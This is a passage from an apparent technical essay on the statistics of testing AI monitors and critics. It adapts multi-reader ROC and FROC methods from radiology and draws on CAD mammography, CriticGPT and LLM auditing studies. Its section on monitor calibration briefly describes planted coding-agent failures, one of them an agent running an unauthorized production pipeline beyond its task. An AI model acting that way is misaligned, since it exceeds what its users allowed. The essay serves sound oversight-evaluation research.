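| Items | 0.12 | 100 | 0.0012 |
| Readers | 0.0025 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Interaction | 0.0875 | 500 | 0.000175 |
| Total | 0.21 | | 0.001875 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.001875, or 0.043, so the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 78%. A tester who treated the 500 readings as independent would divide the whole 0.21 by 500 and get a standard error of 0.020, with an interval from 66% to 74%, less than half as wide as it should be.

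With four times as many readings, the tester can use more proofs or more models:

| Items | Readers | Readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.043 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.037 |

Adding proofs helps more than adding models in this example, but even with unlimited proofs, the standard error for five models would not fall below 0.022, because those five might be unusually good or bad. Adding models helps more if their skill varies a lot. If the standard deviation of skill were 15 points instead of 5, with the total variance unchanged, 400 proofs would give a standard error of 0.070 and 20 models would give 0.049.

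When two methods are tested on the same items with the same readers, the tester can apply the formula to the differences between their scores. A proof that is equally hard with both methods then has no effect on the result, so paired comparisons are usually much more precise than two separate tests.

### Leaving out one item at a time

The formula works directly for a hit rate, because each reading has its own score. An AFROC area has no such scores, since it compares flaws in some items with false marks in others. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz found a way round this in 1992 with the jackknife, a technique that recalculates a result with each item left out in turn. *Chapter 16 DBM method background*, from Chakraborty's online textbook, calls theirs the first truly successful method for studies with several readers and cases. It has four steps:

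1. Calculate the score of each reader with each method on all *N* items.
2. Leave out one item and calculate the score again. Repeat this for every item.
3. Turn each result into a pseudovalue, which stands in for the missing score on that item.
4. Run an analysis of variance on the pseudovalues, treating readers and items as random samples, and test whether the methods differ by more than this variation would explain.

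*Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method* gives the formula for the third step:

pseudovalue = *N* × (score on all items) − (*N* − 1) × (score without this item)

Critic A, with its AFROC area of 0.75 on eight proofs, can serve as an example. Without F4, where it rated the real flaw only 15, A's area would be 11/12, or 0.92. The pseudovalue for F4 is therefore 8 × 0.75 − 7 × 0.92, or −0.42. The other proofs give these results:

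| Proof left out | A's area without it | Pseudovalue |
|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 or C1 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| F3, C2 or C3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C4 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| F4 | 0.92 | −0.42 |

A pseudovalue can be negative or greater than 1, because it measures how much an item raises or lowers the score. The eight pseudovalues average 0.75, the same as the area. Their spread gives a standard error of 0.22.

### Separating the luck of the items

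Obuchowski and Rockette (1995) analyse the readers' scores directly. They model each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the method, an effect of the reader, an interaction between the two, and an error. The errors are correlated because every reader judged the same items.

The method proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate one score for each reader with each method.
2. Use the jackknife or another resampling technique to estimate how strongly the errors vary together. One covariance describes different readers using the same method, and another describes different readers using different methods.
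3. Subtract the second covariance from the first to get *c*. If the result is negative, set *c* to 0.
4. Compare the difference between the methods with its expected variation.

For two methods, the test statistic given by Hillis and Schartz simplifies to

*F* = *d*² / (*s*²/*J* + 2*c*)

where *d* is the difference between the methods' average scores and *s*² is the variance of that difference from reader to reader.

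The term *c* accounts for items that suit one method. If a test set has many algebra slips and one prompt is better for finding them, every model will do better with that prompt. Adding more models won't remove this advantage, so the formula doesn't divide *c* by the number of readers. Items that are easy with both prompts raise both covariances equally, so their effect cancels out.

As an example, suppose five models review the same proofs with two prompts. One prompt asks for a list of objections straight away, and the other asks the model to check every step before listing any. The models have these AFROC areas:

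| Model | List straight away | Check every step first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The variance of the differences is 0.0005, so *s*²/*J* is 0.0001. If *c* is 0.0002, then *F* = 0.0025 / (0.0001 + 0.0004), or 5. The number of degrees of freedom, which determines how large *F* must be, is

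(*J* − 1) × ((*s*²/*J* + 2*c*) / (*s*²/*J*))² = 4 × 5² = 100

With 100 degrees of freedom, an *F* of 5 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.006 to 0.094. A simple paired test on the five differences would leave out *c* and give a narrower interval, from 0.022 to 0.078, which is valid for these particular proofs but understates the uncertainty about new ones.

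Estimates of *c* can be negative by chance even when the true value can't be. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) simulated studies of two identical methods and found that without the rule in step 3, the estimated variance of the difference could be negative. This also happened fairly often when the methods were nearly identical, so it can affect comparisons between two versions of a prompt that differ by a sentence.

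### Why any location score will do

Both analyses need only one score for each combination of reader and method, plus a way to recalculate it, so the score can be an ROC area, an LROC area, a weighted AFROC area or a hit rate at a fixed rate of false marks. For the fully crossed design, the two analyses give the same answer if they use the same score and both use the jackknife. Hillis and Schartz prefer Obuchowski and Rockette's version because its quantities are easier to interpret and it covers designs that aren't fully crossed.

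*Chapter 34 Analyzing FROC data* compares two scores on data from four radiologists who marked lesions under five imaging conditions. Both analyses treat readers and cases as random. The best condition beat the worst by 0.055 in weighted AFROC area (95% interval 0.030 to 0.080) and by 0.042 in ROC area (0.007 to 0.077). The same six pairs of conditions differed significantly with both scores, but the AFROC interval was narrower and further from zero. The chapter points out that one dataset can't prove that the AFROC is generally more sensitive.

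Researchers already use this combination to test AI. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* compares readers' weighted AFROC scores on chest X-rays with and without the software. The free package *RJafroc* (2022), by Chakraborty and Xuetong Zhai, runs both methods on ROC and FROC data and can compare one AI system with a group of radiologists who read the same cases.

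### Claims about these readers or about readers in general

The tester has to decide whether the readers are a sample from a larger group (random, in statistical terms) or the only readers of interest (fixed). The same distinction applies to items.

Hillis and Schartz show what the choice costs with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. The data cover 45 patients with a tear and 69 without. The average ROC areas were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044, with a 95% interval from just below 0 to 0.088. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05, a new study with five readers would need:

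| What the conclusion covers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Similar readers and similar cases | 213 |
| Only these five readers, but similar cases | 126 |
| Similar readers, but only these cases | 166 |

If the conclusion is meant to apply to other readers and cases, adding one reader reduces the number of cases needed from 213 to 170, but with only three readers even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for a claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and saying so, because published studies too often don't make clear who their conclusions apply to.

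Items can also be fixed. Chapter 34 describes a CT study that scanned a single artificial chest at four radiation doses and processed the scans in two ways. Because the study used only one chest, its analysis generalizes to other readers but not to other chests. The study averaged over the two kinds of processing to compare doses, and over the doses to compare kinds of processing. This required seven comparisons, six between doses and one between kinds of processing, instead of the 28 needed to compare all eight combinations with one another. A tester with four prompts and two reasoning settings could do the same.

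The interval matters more than whether the result is significant. In the MRI study, the interval includes both no difference and a difference of 0.08. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to doctors, the study is inconclusive. A result with an interval from −0.01 to 0.01 would also be non-significant, but it would show that the two scans are practically equivalent.

A tester who only wants to know whether a cheaper overseer is good enough needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the cheaper overseer is worse by less than a margin chosen beforehand. If the margin is 0.03 and the cheaper overseer is really 0.02 better, the test needs about as many items as detecting a difference of 0.05 would. If the two are really equal, it needs a lot more items, as many as detecting a difference of 0.03 would.

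### What counts as a reader

A study with five radiologists has five readers, but the number of readers is less clear when a tester runs three models with four prompts ten times each. Changing the model, the prompt wording or only the random sampling will produce different answers, and each kind of variation supports a different claim.

| What the tester varies | What the result then covers |
|---|---|
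| Repeated runs of one model with one prompt | The chance variation of that overseer |
| The wording of the prompt | Similar instructions to the same model |
| Versions of a model from one developer | Closely related models |
| Models from different developers | Models more generally |

Repeated runs are the easiest data to collect but add the least precision. In the example with five models and 100 proofs, suppose that 0.05 of the 0.0875 interaction variance comes from chance differences between runs. If the tester runs every model ten times on every proof, that part of the variance shrinks to a tenth, but the standard error falls only from 0.043 to 0.042. Treating the resulting 5,000 readings as independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.006.

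A few repeats are still worthwhile, because a tester can't otherwise separate a model's run-to-run variation from the effect of the items. A model can repeat the test immediately in a new session, whereas radiologists need weeks or months between readings to forget the films.

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they may also share blind spots. *Tampered ML* gives some evidence of this. Among pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders, Ebadian and colleagues found that several models were less confident when the original design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Opus models. It was visible in GPT-5.5 but much weaker in GPT-5.4, so models from the same developer can still differ.

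Suppose four of the five models in the example come from one developer, and their skill levels have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. The variance due to readers rises from 0.0005 to 0.0012, about the same as with two unrelated models. The standard error of the average score rises from 0.043 to 0.051.

What should count as one reader depends on the claim. If the claim is that checking every step helps critics in general, each reader should be a model, and the tester should include models from at least four or five developers. Each model's score can be an average over several prompt wordings and runs. Five models with four wordings each are still five readers, because a model's strengths and weaknesses affect its results under all four wordings. If all the models used the same wording, the result might depend on that wording.

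Someone choosing between two particular overseers only has to find out how the difference between their scores would change with other items. Because the two overseers are fixed, this doesn't require a sample of readers. The jackknife works here too, applied to the difference instead of the score. Ebadian and colleagues' error bars are of this kind. They show how a given model's accuracy would vary with other papers, but not how it would vary with another prompt.

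### Three runs that always agreed

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, didn't count repeated runs as new evidence. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict how patients would fare, then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some copies predicted too low a risk for one group of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as a certain age.

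GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could enter invented patients and see the predictions, but it couldn't look inside the models and didn't know which ones had a planted flaw. A program scored each audit, counting it as a success only if it identified the right group, the right risk factor, or a jump in the right input at about the right value.

The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. But the three runs on a given model always agreed. They all found the flaw in 23 models, and they all missed it in the remaining one, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The second and third runs therefore added nothing to the evidence about how many flaws the auditor can find. Liu and Yang calculate the effective number of runs as

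effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per model and *ρ* is the correlation between runs on the same model. Here that is 72 / (1 + 2 × 1), or 24. If the correlation had been 0.5, it would have been 36.

With an effective number of 24, the 95% interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%. Even the wider interval doesn't account for the 24 flawed models being variants of eight originals trained on one dataset, or for the use of only one language model as the auditor. The prompt also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, so the result doesn't show how well the auditor would find an unnamed kind. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds found all 24.

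### Flaws in the same item, items from the same source

Flaws also come in groups. Suppose a test has 40 proofs with five flaws each, and a critic finds 60% of the 200 flaws. If the results for each flaw were independent, the standard error would be 0.035. But if the critic finds all five flaws in some proofs and none in the rest, there are only 40 independent results, and the standard error is 0.077.

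The remedy is to leave out or resample whole items. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, scored four teeth in each of 56 cases. To compare image filters, the researchers left out one case at a time, with all four teeth, instead of one tooth at a time. This kept the analysis from treating four results from one mouth as if they came from four patients.

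Some statistical models assume that the marks in an item are independent. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, assume this to fit a smooth curve instead of the usual straight lines between points. Like Chakraborty's search model, theirs separates finding candidates from rating them. The method gives confidence intervals for the area under the curve and for the share of flaws hit at a fixed rate of false alarms, which they say no earlier FROC method could do.

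Bandos and colleagues had already criticized this kind of assumption as hard to justify. Sun and colleagues reply that a detection program's result at one place is unlikely to affect its result at another, and their simulations still gave good results when the dependence was mild. That defence is reasonable for a program that rates each spot separately, but weaker for a language model that writes its objections one after another, because each can influence the next. For example, a critic that has called step 3 wrong may object to everything that relies on it. Resampling whole proofs is safer for such a model.

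The same problem arises when several items come from one source. Suppose a tester makes ten copies of each of 20 papers and plants a different flaw in each copy, for a total of 200 items. If the correlation between items from the same paper is 0.2, Liu and Yang's formula gives an effective number of 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 71. Ebadian and colleagues sometimes had several pairs from one paper, so they calculated their intervals by resampling papers and keeping all the pairs from each paper together. A tester whose items are agent runs should likewise resample tasks and keep all the runs on each task together.

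### Pooling ratings from different readers

Two readers can be equally good and still use the rating scale differently. Suppose one reader rates a flawed proof 90 and a clean one 70, while another rates the same proofs 50 and 30. Each rates the flawed proof higher, so each has an ROC area of 1. If a tester pools the four ratings, the second reader's 50 for the flawed proof falls below the first reader's 70 for the clean one. One of the four flawed-clean pairs is then in the wrong order, and the area drops to 0.75.

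*Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* reanalysed two X-ray studies that had used ROCFIT, an older program designed for a single reader. Researchers with several readers had to pool the readers' ratings to use it. Both multi-reader methods avoid pooling by calculating a separate score for each reader and then averaging the scores.

Language models can differ even more than radiologists in how they use a scale. In *Tampered ML*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, so its ratings couldn't separate its good judgments from its bad ones. Pooling them with another model's ratings would change the other model's curve without adding information. For an average curve, Chapter 34 recommends averaging the readers' hit rates at each false-positive fraction, because a rating of 80 may mean something different to each reader.

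### Rules chosen after the results are in

Luck inflates the score of a threshold chosen on the test set, as it does for a position rule. A threshold of 50 works well for critic A's eight proofs, but 30 or 70 might work better for another eight, so the tester should choose the threshold using items outside the test set.

Even with a target false alarm rate, a tester still has to choose the threshold using the test data. Suppose the tester sets it so that the overseer flags five of 50 clean proofs, or 10%. With so few proofs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 21%. A hit rate reported "at 10% false alarms" needs an interval that accounts for this uncertainty, as Sun and colleagues' method does.

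Changing the rule for what counts as a false mark can alter the result far more. In the clinical audits, GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems in the models, and Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them. Before the test, they decided that a reported jump or group difference had to be at least 0.25 on the model's internal log-odds scale. They expected at most 10% of the reports to fail the checks, but 60% did.

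Liu and Yang then examined the 655 failures. In 412 of them, the reported problem was real but smaller than the limit, and in another 79 it was present for at least 5% of the patients. The other 164 reports described something they couldn't find in the model at all. Among the reports they could check, the share of false marks is 60% under the original rule and 15% under the one they worked out afterwards.

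Both figures are useful because many of the failed reports were trivial rather than invented. But the looser rule has no minimum size, and some of the jumps it accepts are below 0.05. Liu and Yang publish both figures and state that they chose the later limits after seeing the results, so only the 60% comes from the test they planned. To check whether 15% is a fair estimate of how often this auditor invents problems, someone would have to set the looser rule in advance and apply it to new models.

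## Setting the alarm threshold and predicting performance in use

Many test sets contain about as many flawed items as clean ones. Flaws can be much rarer in real work, and then most flags can be false alarms even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 agent runs, of which 100 are flawed. It flags 80 of the flawed runs and correctly locates the flaw in 60 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean runs.

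| Alert | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed run, right place | 60 | 10.4% |
| Flawed run, wrong place | 20 | 3.5% |
| Clean run | 495 | 86.1% |
| Total | 575 | 100% |

Only 13.9% of the alerts concern a flawed run. In a test with 100 flawed and 100 clean runs, the same overseer would raise 85 alerts, and 94% of them would concern a flawed run.

For half of the alerts to point at a flaw, the overseer could flag at most 40 clean runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A small test can't show that the rate is this low, because the overseer would have to review about 750 clean runs without a false alarm before a tester could be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.4%.

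The 20 misplaced alerts count as successes in a verdict score, but a reviewer who finds the named step sound will probably close the alert. The run still deserves some suspicion, because 20 of the 515 runs whose named step is sound are flawed (3.9%), compared with 20 of the 9,425 runs with no alert (0.2%). A reviewer would have to reread about 26 runs in full for each flaw found in the first group, and about 470 in the second.

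### What each kind of error costs

Here is the same overseer at three thresholds, with invented figures for the strict and lax ones:

| Threshold | Flaws located | Flawed runs flagged at the wrong place | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 10 | 99 |
| Middle | 60 | 20 | 495 |
| Lax | 64 | 28 | 1,980 |

Let a wasted check cost 1 and a missed flaw cost *M*. If the reviewer closes an alert whose named place is sound, a wrong location costs both a wasted check and a missed flaw. The total is then

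cost = *M* × (flaws not located) + wrong locations + clean runs flagged

| Cost of a missed flaw | Strict | Middle | Lax | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 checks | 1,609 | 1,715 | 3,088 | Strict |
| 200 checks | 10,109 | 8,515 | 9,208 | Middle |
| 500 checks | 25,109 | 20,515 | 20,008 | Lax |

A tester who ignored whether the overseer located the flaw would choose too lax a threshold in the first two rows. If a missed flaw counts as much as 30 checks, the middle threshold would seem best, and if it counts as much as 200, the lax one would.

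Few people can quantify the harm of a missed flaw, but reviewers may be able to say how many extra checks they would do to find one more. Moving from the strict to the middle threshold locates 10 more flaws and wastes 406 more checks, or about 41 for each additional flaw. If reviewers have time for only 200 alerts, they need the strict threshold, which produces 159.

### Different measures, different thresholds

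For verdicts, the best threshold is at the point on the ROC curve where

slope = (clean items / flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one run in 100 is flawed and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 99/50, or about 2. The tester should keep lowering the threshold as long as flagging another percentage point of clean runs raises sensitivity by at least two points.

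A common shortcut is to maximize the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This picks the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. When 1% of runs are flawed, this treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not it is.

*CAD optimal operating point*, a chapter of Chakraborty's online textbook, compares the Youden index with the weighted AFROC area as a way to choose the threshold for a detection program. The AFROC area has a best threshold because dropping weak marks can raise it, as it did for critic A. The chapter uses the radiological search model to simulate programs that find 90% of lesions as candidates but differ in how many false candidates they find:

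| False candidates per case | False marks per case (AFROC) | Lesions hit (AFROC) | False marks per case (Youden) | Lesions hit (Youden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 88% | 0.14 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.17 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 69% | 0.23 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 50% | 0.27 | 47% |

The AFROC threshold is laxer in every row, although the order reverses for very poor programs. Both thresholds become stricter as the number of false candidates grows. Maximizing the ROC area would not help set a threshold, because under the chapter's model the area is always largest when the program shows every mark.

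In an example based on a real mammography program, choosing the threshold by AFROC area gives 0.28 false marks per image and finds 68% of lesions, while choosing it by the Youden index gives 0.16 and finds 63%. The AFROC areas are 0.774 and 0.770, a difference too small to justify showing radiologists 70% more false marks. Neither measure accounts for how rare disease is in practice, so a tester can use the AFROC area to compare overseers but should choose the threshold by weighing the harm from missed flaws against the harm from false alarms.

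### What calibrated ratings add

A mark's rating is calibrated if it matches the chance that the mark is a hit, so that 70% of marks rated 70% are hits. If missing a flaw is as bad as making *M* checks, the threshold for calibrated ratings is 1/(*M* + 1), or about 2% when *M* is 50. Marks rated above the threshold are worth checking.

Ratings that are calibrated on a test set can be far too high in real work. Suppose an overseer rates a run 90% likely to be flawed, and this is accurate when half the runs are flawed. The odds that the run is flawed are then 9 to 1. If only one run in 100 is flawed, the odds fall to 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. This correction assumes that flaws are rarer in real work but no harder to recognize.

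Good ranking isn't enough for a fixed alarm threshold. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models used a 1-to-10 scale to rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding-agent runs. An AI editor had planted the failures in real sessions. In one run, the agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests but also ran a full production pipeline. In another, it committed a website token that is public by design.

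| Run | Reference score | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized production run | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Public token | 2 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

With an alarm threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both runs, and the other two models would flag neither. Yet Opus 4.8 ranked runs better than any other single model (a correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores). It would be a good choice for finding the worst 50 runs, but the alarm threshold would have to be set to match how it tends to score.

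Averaging several runs of one model reduced random variation but not the model's bias. Combining models from different developers worked better because their biases partly cancelled out. The reference scores came from a more elaborate pipeline of language models, so the study measures agreement with that pipeline. The study also measures severity rather than the chance that a mark is right, and a monitor needs to be calibrated separately for severity and for that chance.

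### Computer-aided mammography in practice

Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs for mammography mark suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides which to pursue. In an early test, reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a program marked 10 of 11 cancers that earlier readers had overlooked. With its help, 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32%, but they also recalled more women without cancer (24%, up from 17%). The program marked 82% of the normal cases.

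US regulators approved CAD for mammography in 1998. A large study of routine screening from 1998 to 2002 included seven facilities that adopted it:

| | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Healthy women flagged | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in false alarms was clear, but the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Across all 43 facilities, the ROC area was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The American College of Radiology (2007) objected that accuracy fell because of false positives, not because radiologists found fewer cancers. It added that newer software might do better, and that the study couldn't show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without CAD. A 2011 follow-up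 again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

With newer equipment and more experienced radiologists, CAD still improved accuracy little, if at all. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference.

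Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. Mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, so radiologists may have used it on harder cases.

One explanation is that cancer is rare. Even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic view, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to benefit from that one correct mark. Another is that radiologists may take the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing is wrong. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. A tester who measures only how many flaws an overseer marks would miss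 both problems.

These programs are old, so the figures don't predict how well current AI would do. But they show why testing the program by itself, on selected cases, can't replace testing the people using it.

### Rare cancers and laboratory conditions

Readers may also change their own threshold when disease is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the mammograms were from cancer cases.

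The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though this difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. This suggests that many of the missed cancers were visible, but that readers were less inclined to report them, or stopped looking sooner, when cancer was rare.

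Other differences between the clinic and the laboratory could have contributed, and other studies disagree about which setting produces better readings. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists did better and differed less from one another in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in the laboratory. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that scores were generally higher under test conditions. They note that readers in two earlier studies had extra information in the clinic, such as ultrasound images.

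Soh and colleagues also measured how well test decisions agreed with the same readers' original clinical reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.69 to 0.73, not far below the 0.77 for other readers who took the same test twice. A test can therefore reflect a group's work reasonably well and still give a wrong estimate of the group's sensitivity.

A language model that sees each run in a new session can't learn from experience that flaws are rare, although it may get some idea of how likely they are from its prompt. The person reviewing its alerts does learn from experience, and after dismissing six alerts out of seven may start to dismiss real ones too. A tester can measure this effect by adding runs with known flaws to the live queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and counting how many the overseer and reviewer together catch. The tester should add few enough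 runs that flaws don't become noticeably more common, and must stop the added runs from triggering any real action.

### Stopping after the first finding

Satisfaction of search, which the radiological search model leaves out, can also cause misses. *Why we still miss breast cancers* gives the example of a reader who finds a cancer in one breast and overlooks a second in the other. The paper recommends a fixed search pattern and a systematic second review.

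Someone reviewing the circle proof could confirm the mixed-up signs in step 5, send the proof back and never reach the fatal gap in step 9. To measure this effect, a tester can make two versions of each proof, one with both flaws and one with only the later flaw. If reviewers find the later flaw less often when the earlier one is present, they are probably stopping too soon. The same test works for an AI critic. In both cases, checking the whole proof again after a repair is a simple precaution.

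### CriticGPT and its users

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of people working with an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticize short programs. Contractors planted bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and were asked to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

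The critic also invented far more problems than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage it criticized. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques. Setting the bonus is like setting an alarm threshold, and they did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

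In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, the team's reviews were no more comprehensive but contained fewer invented problems, so people mainly helped by removing those. Contractors often deleted comments but less often added any.

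A trained critic also looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating in 6% of cases. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and its critique may have swayed the contractors.

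CriticGPT is now mostly of historical interest. The study used short programs, did not examine bugs spread over many lines, and did not test its assumption that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

### What a wrong critique does to correct work

Many systems now send a critique back to the model that wrote the work without a person first deleting false objections. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this setup with 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions, and Gemini had one chance to revise each rejected solution.

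| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Answers repaired | Answers damaged | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors in its own work, but its gain of six answers could be due to chance. The gain of 12 answers with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the difference between the two reviewers was not.

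Self-review did little damage mainly because Gemini ignored most of its own false objections. It kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where it had wrongly rejected a correct one, and switched to a wrong answer in the other three. In one of those three, the reviewer cited an irrelevant theorem about circles, and Gemini changed the correct answer, 17, to 7. If Gemini had switched to a wrong answer in all 18 cases, only 43 answers would have been right, fewer than with no review.

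Three cases are too few to show how often following a false critique ruins correct work. Reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have encouraged false objections because a complete solution could have looked as if it lacked steps.

Acting on a correct rejection did not guarantee a repair either. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, Gemini replaced 12 wrong answers with right ones and another 12 with different wrong ones. Tanveer also cites a 2026 study, *Detection without correction*, in which 53% to 94% of revisions were wrong even though the reviewer had correctly flagged an error. In another study Tanveer cites, a system with a more precise reviewer did worse than its rival because the reviewer's critiques were less likely to change the final answer.

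Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision should count for more than the number of errors it detects. Precision matters even more when errors are rare. Almost half of the answers in this test were wrong. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were wrong, and the repair and damage rates stayed the same, self-review would repair about 19 answers and damage about 570. At those rates, it would help only if more than about 24% of the answers were wrong before review.

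With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the system would repair about 25 of the 100 wrong answers. It damaged none of the 52 right answers in the test, but its true damage rate could still be more than 5%, which would mean damaging over 500 of the 9,900 right answers. To be 95% confident that the system would repair more answers than it damaged, a tester would need to see it damage none of about 1,200 right answers.

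## Changing how AI monitors and critics are tested and trained

Many existing tests of AI overseers already record where each flaw is, and some include clean items. Few do both and also ask for the overseer's confidence, so most give only part of the curves that radiologists use. The missing part often takes little work to add, because the people who built the test already have the material.

### Tests that ask for the first wrong step

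ProcessBench, a common test for overseers of mathematics, contains 3,400 solutions that 12 language models wrote to problems ranging from primary school to olympiad level. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) describe the overseer's task as naming the earliest wrong step in a solution or concluding that every step is correct. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The overseer gets credit for an incorrect solution only if it names the earliest wrong step. This is a different F1 from the one that combines precision and recall.

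The format is close to an LROC test without ratings. Since there is no threshold to vary, the result is a single point on the LROC curve, and F1 then merges the point's two coordinates. An F1 of 67.5, the best score in *ScalePRM*, could describe either of these invented overseers, which each check 20,000 solutions, 200 of them flawed:

| Correct solutions cleared | Flaws located | F1 | Number of flaws located | Number of false alarms |
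|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 67.5 | 108 | 1,980 |
| 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5 | 135 | 6,435 |

F1 also counts accepting a flawed solution and rejecting it for the wrong step as the same failure. A tester can separate the two without new data, because the overseer's answer shows which one happened. Asking the overseer for a rating as well would let the tester plot a curve instead of a single point.

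The meaning of "positive" can confuse readers of these papers. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) and *AdvancedMathBench* use "true positive rate" for the share of correct work that the verifier accepts. In medicine, where a positive result means disease, the equivalent measure is called specificity.

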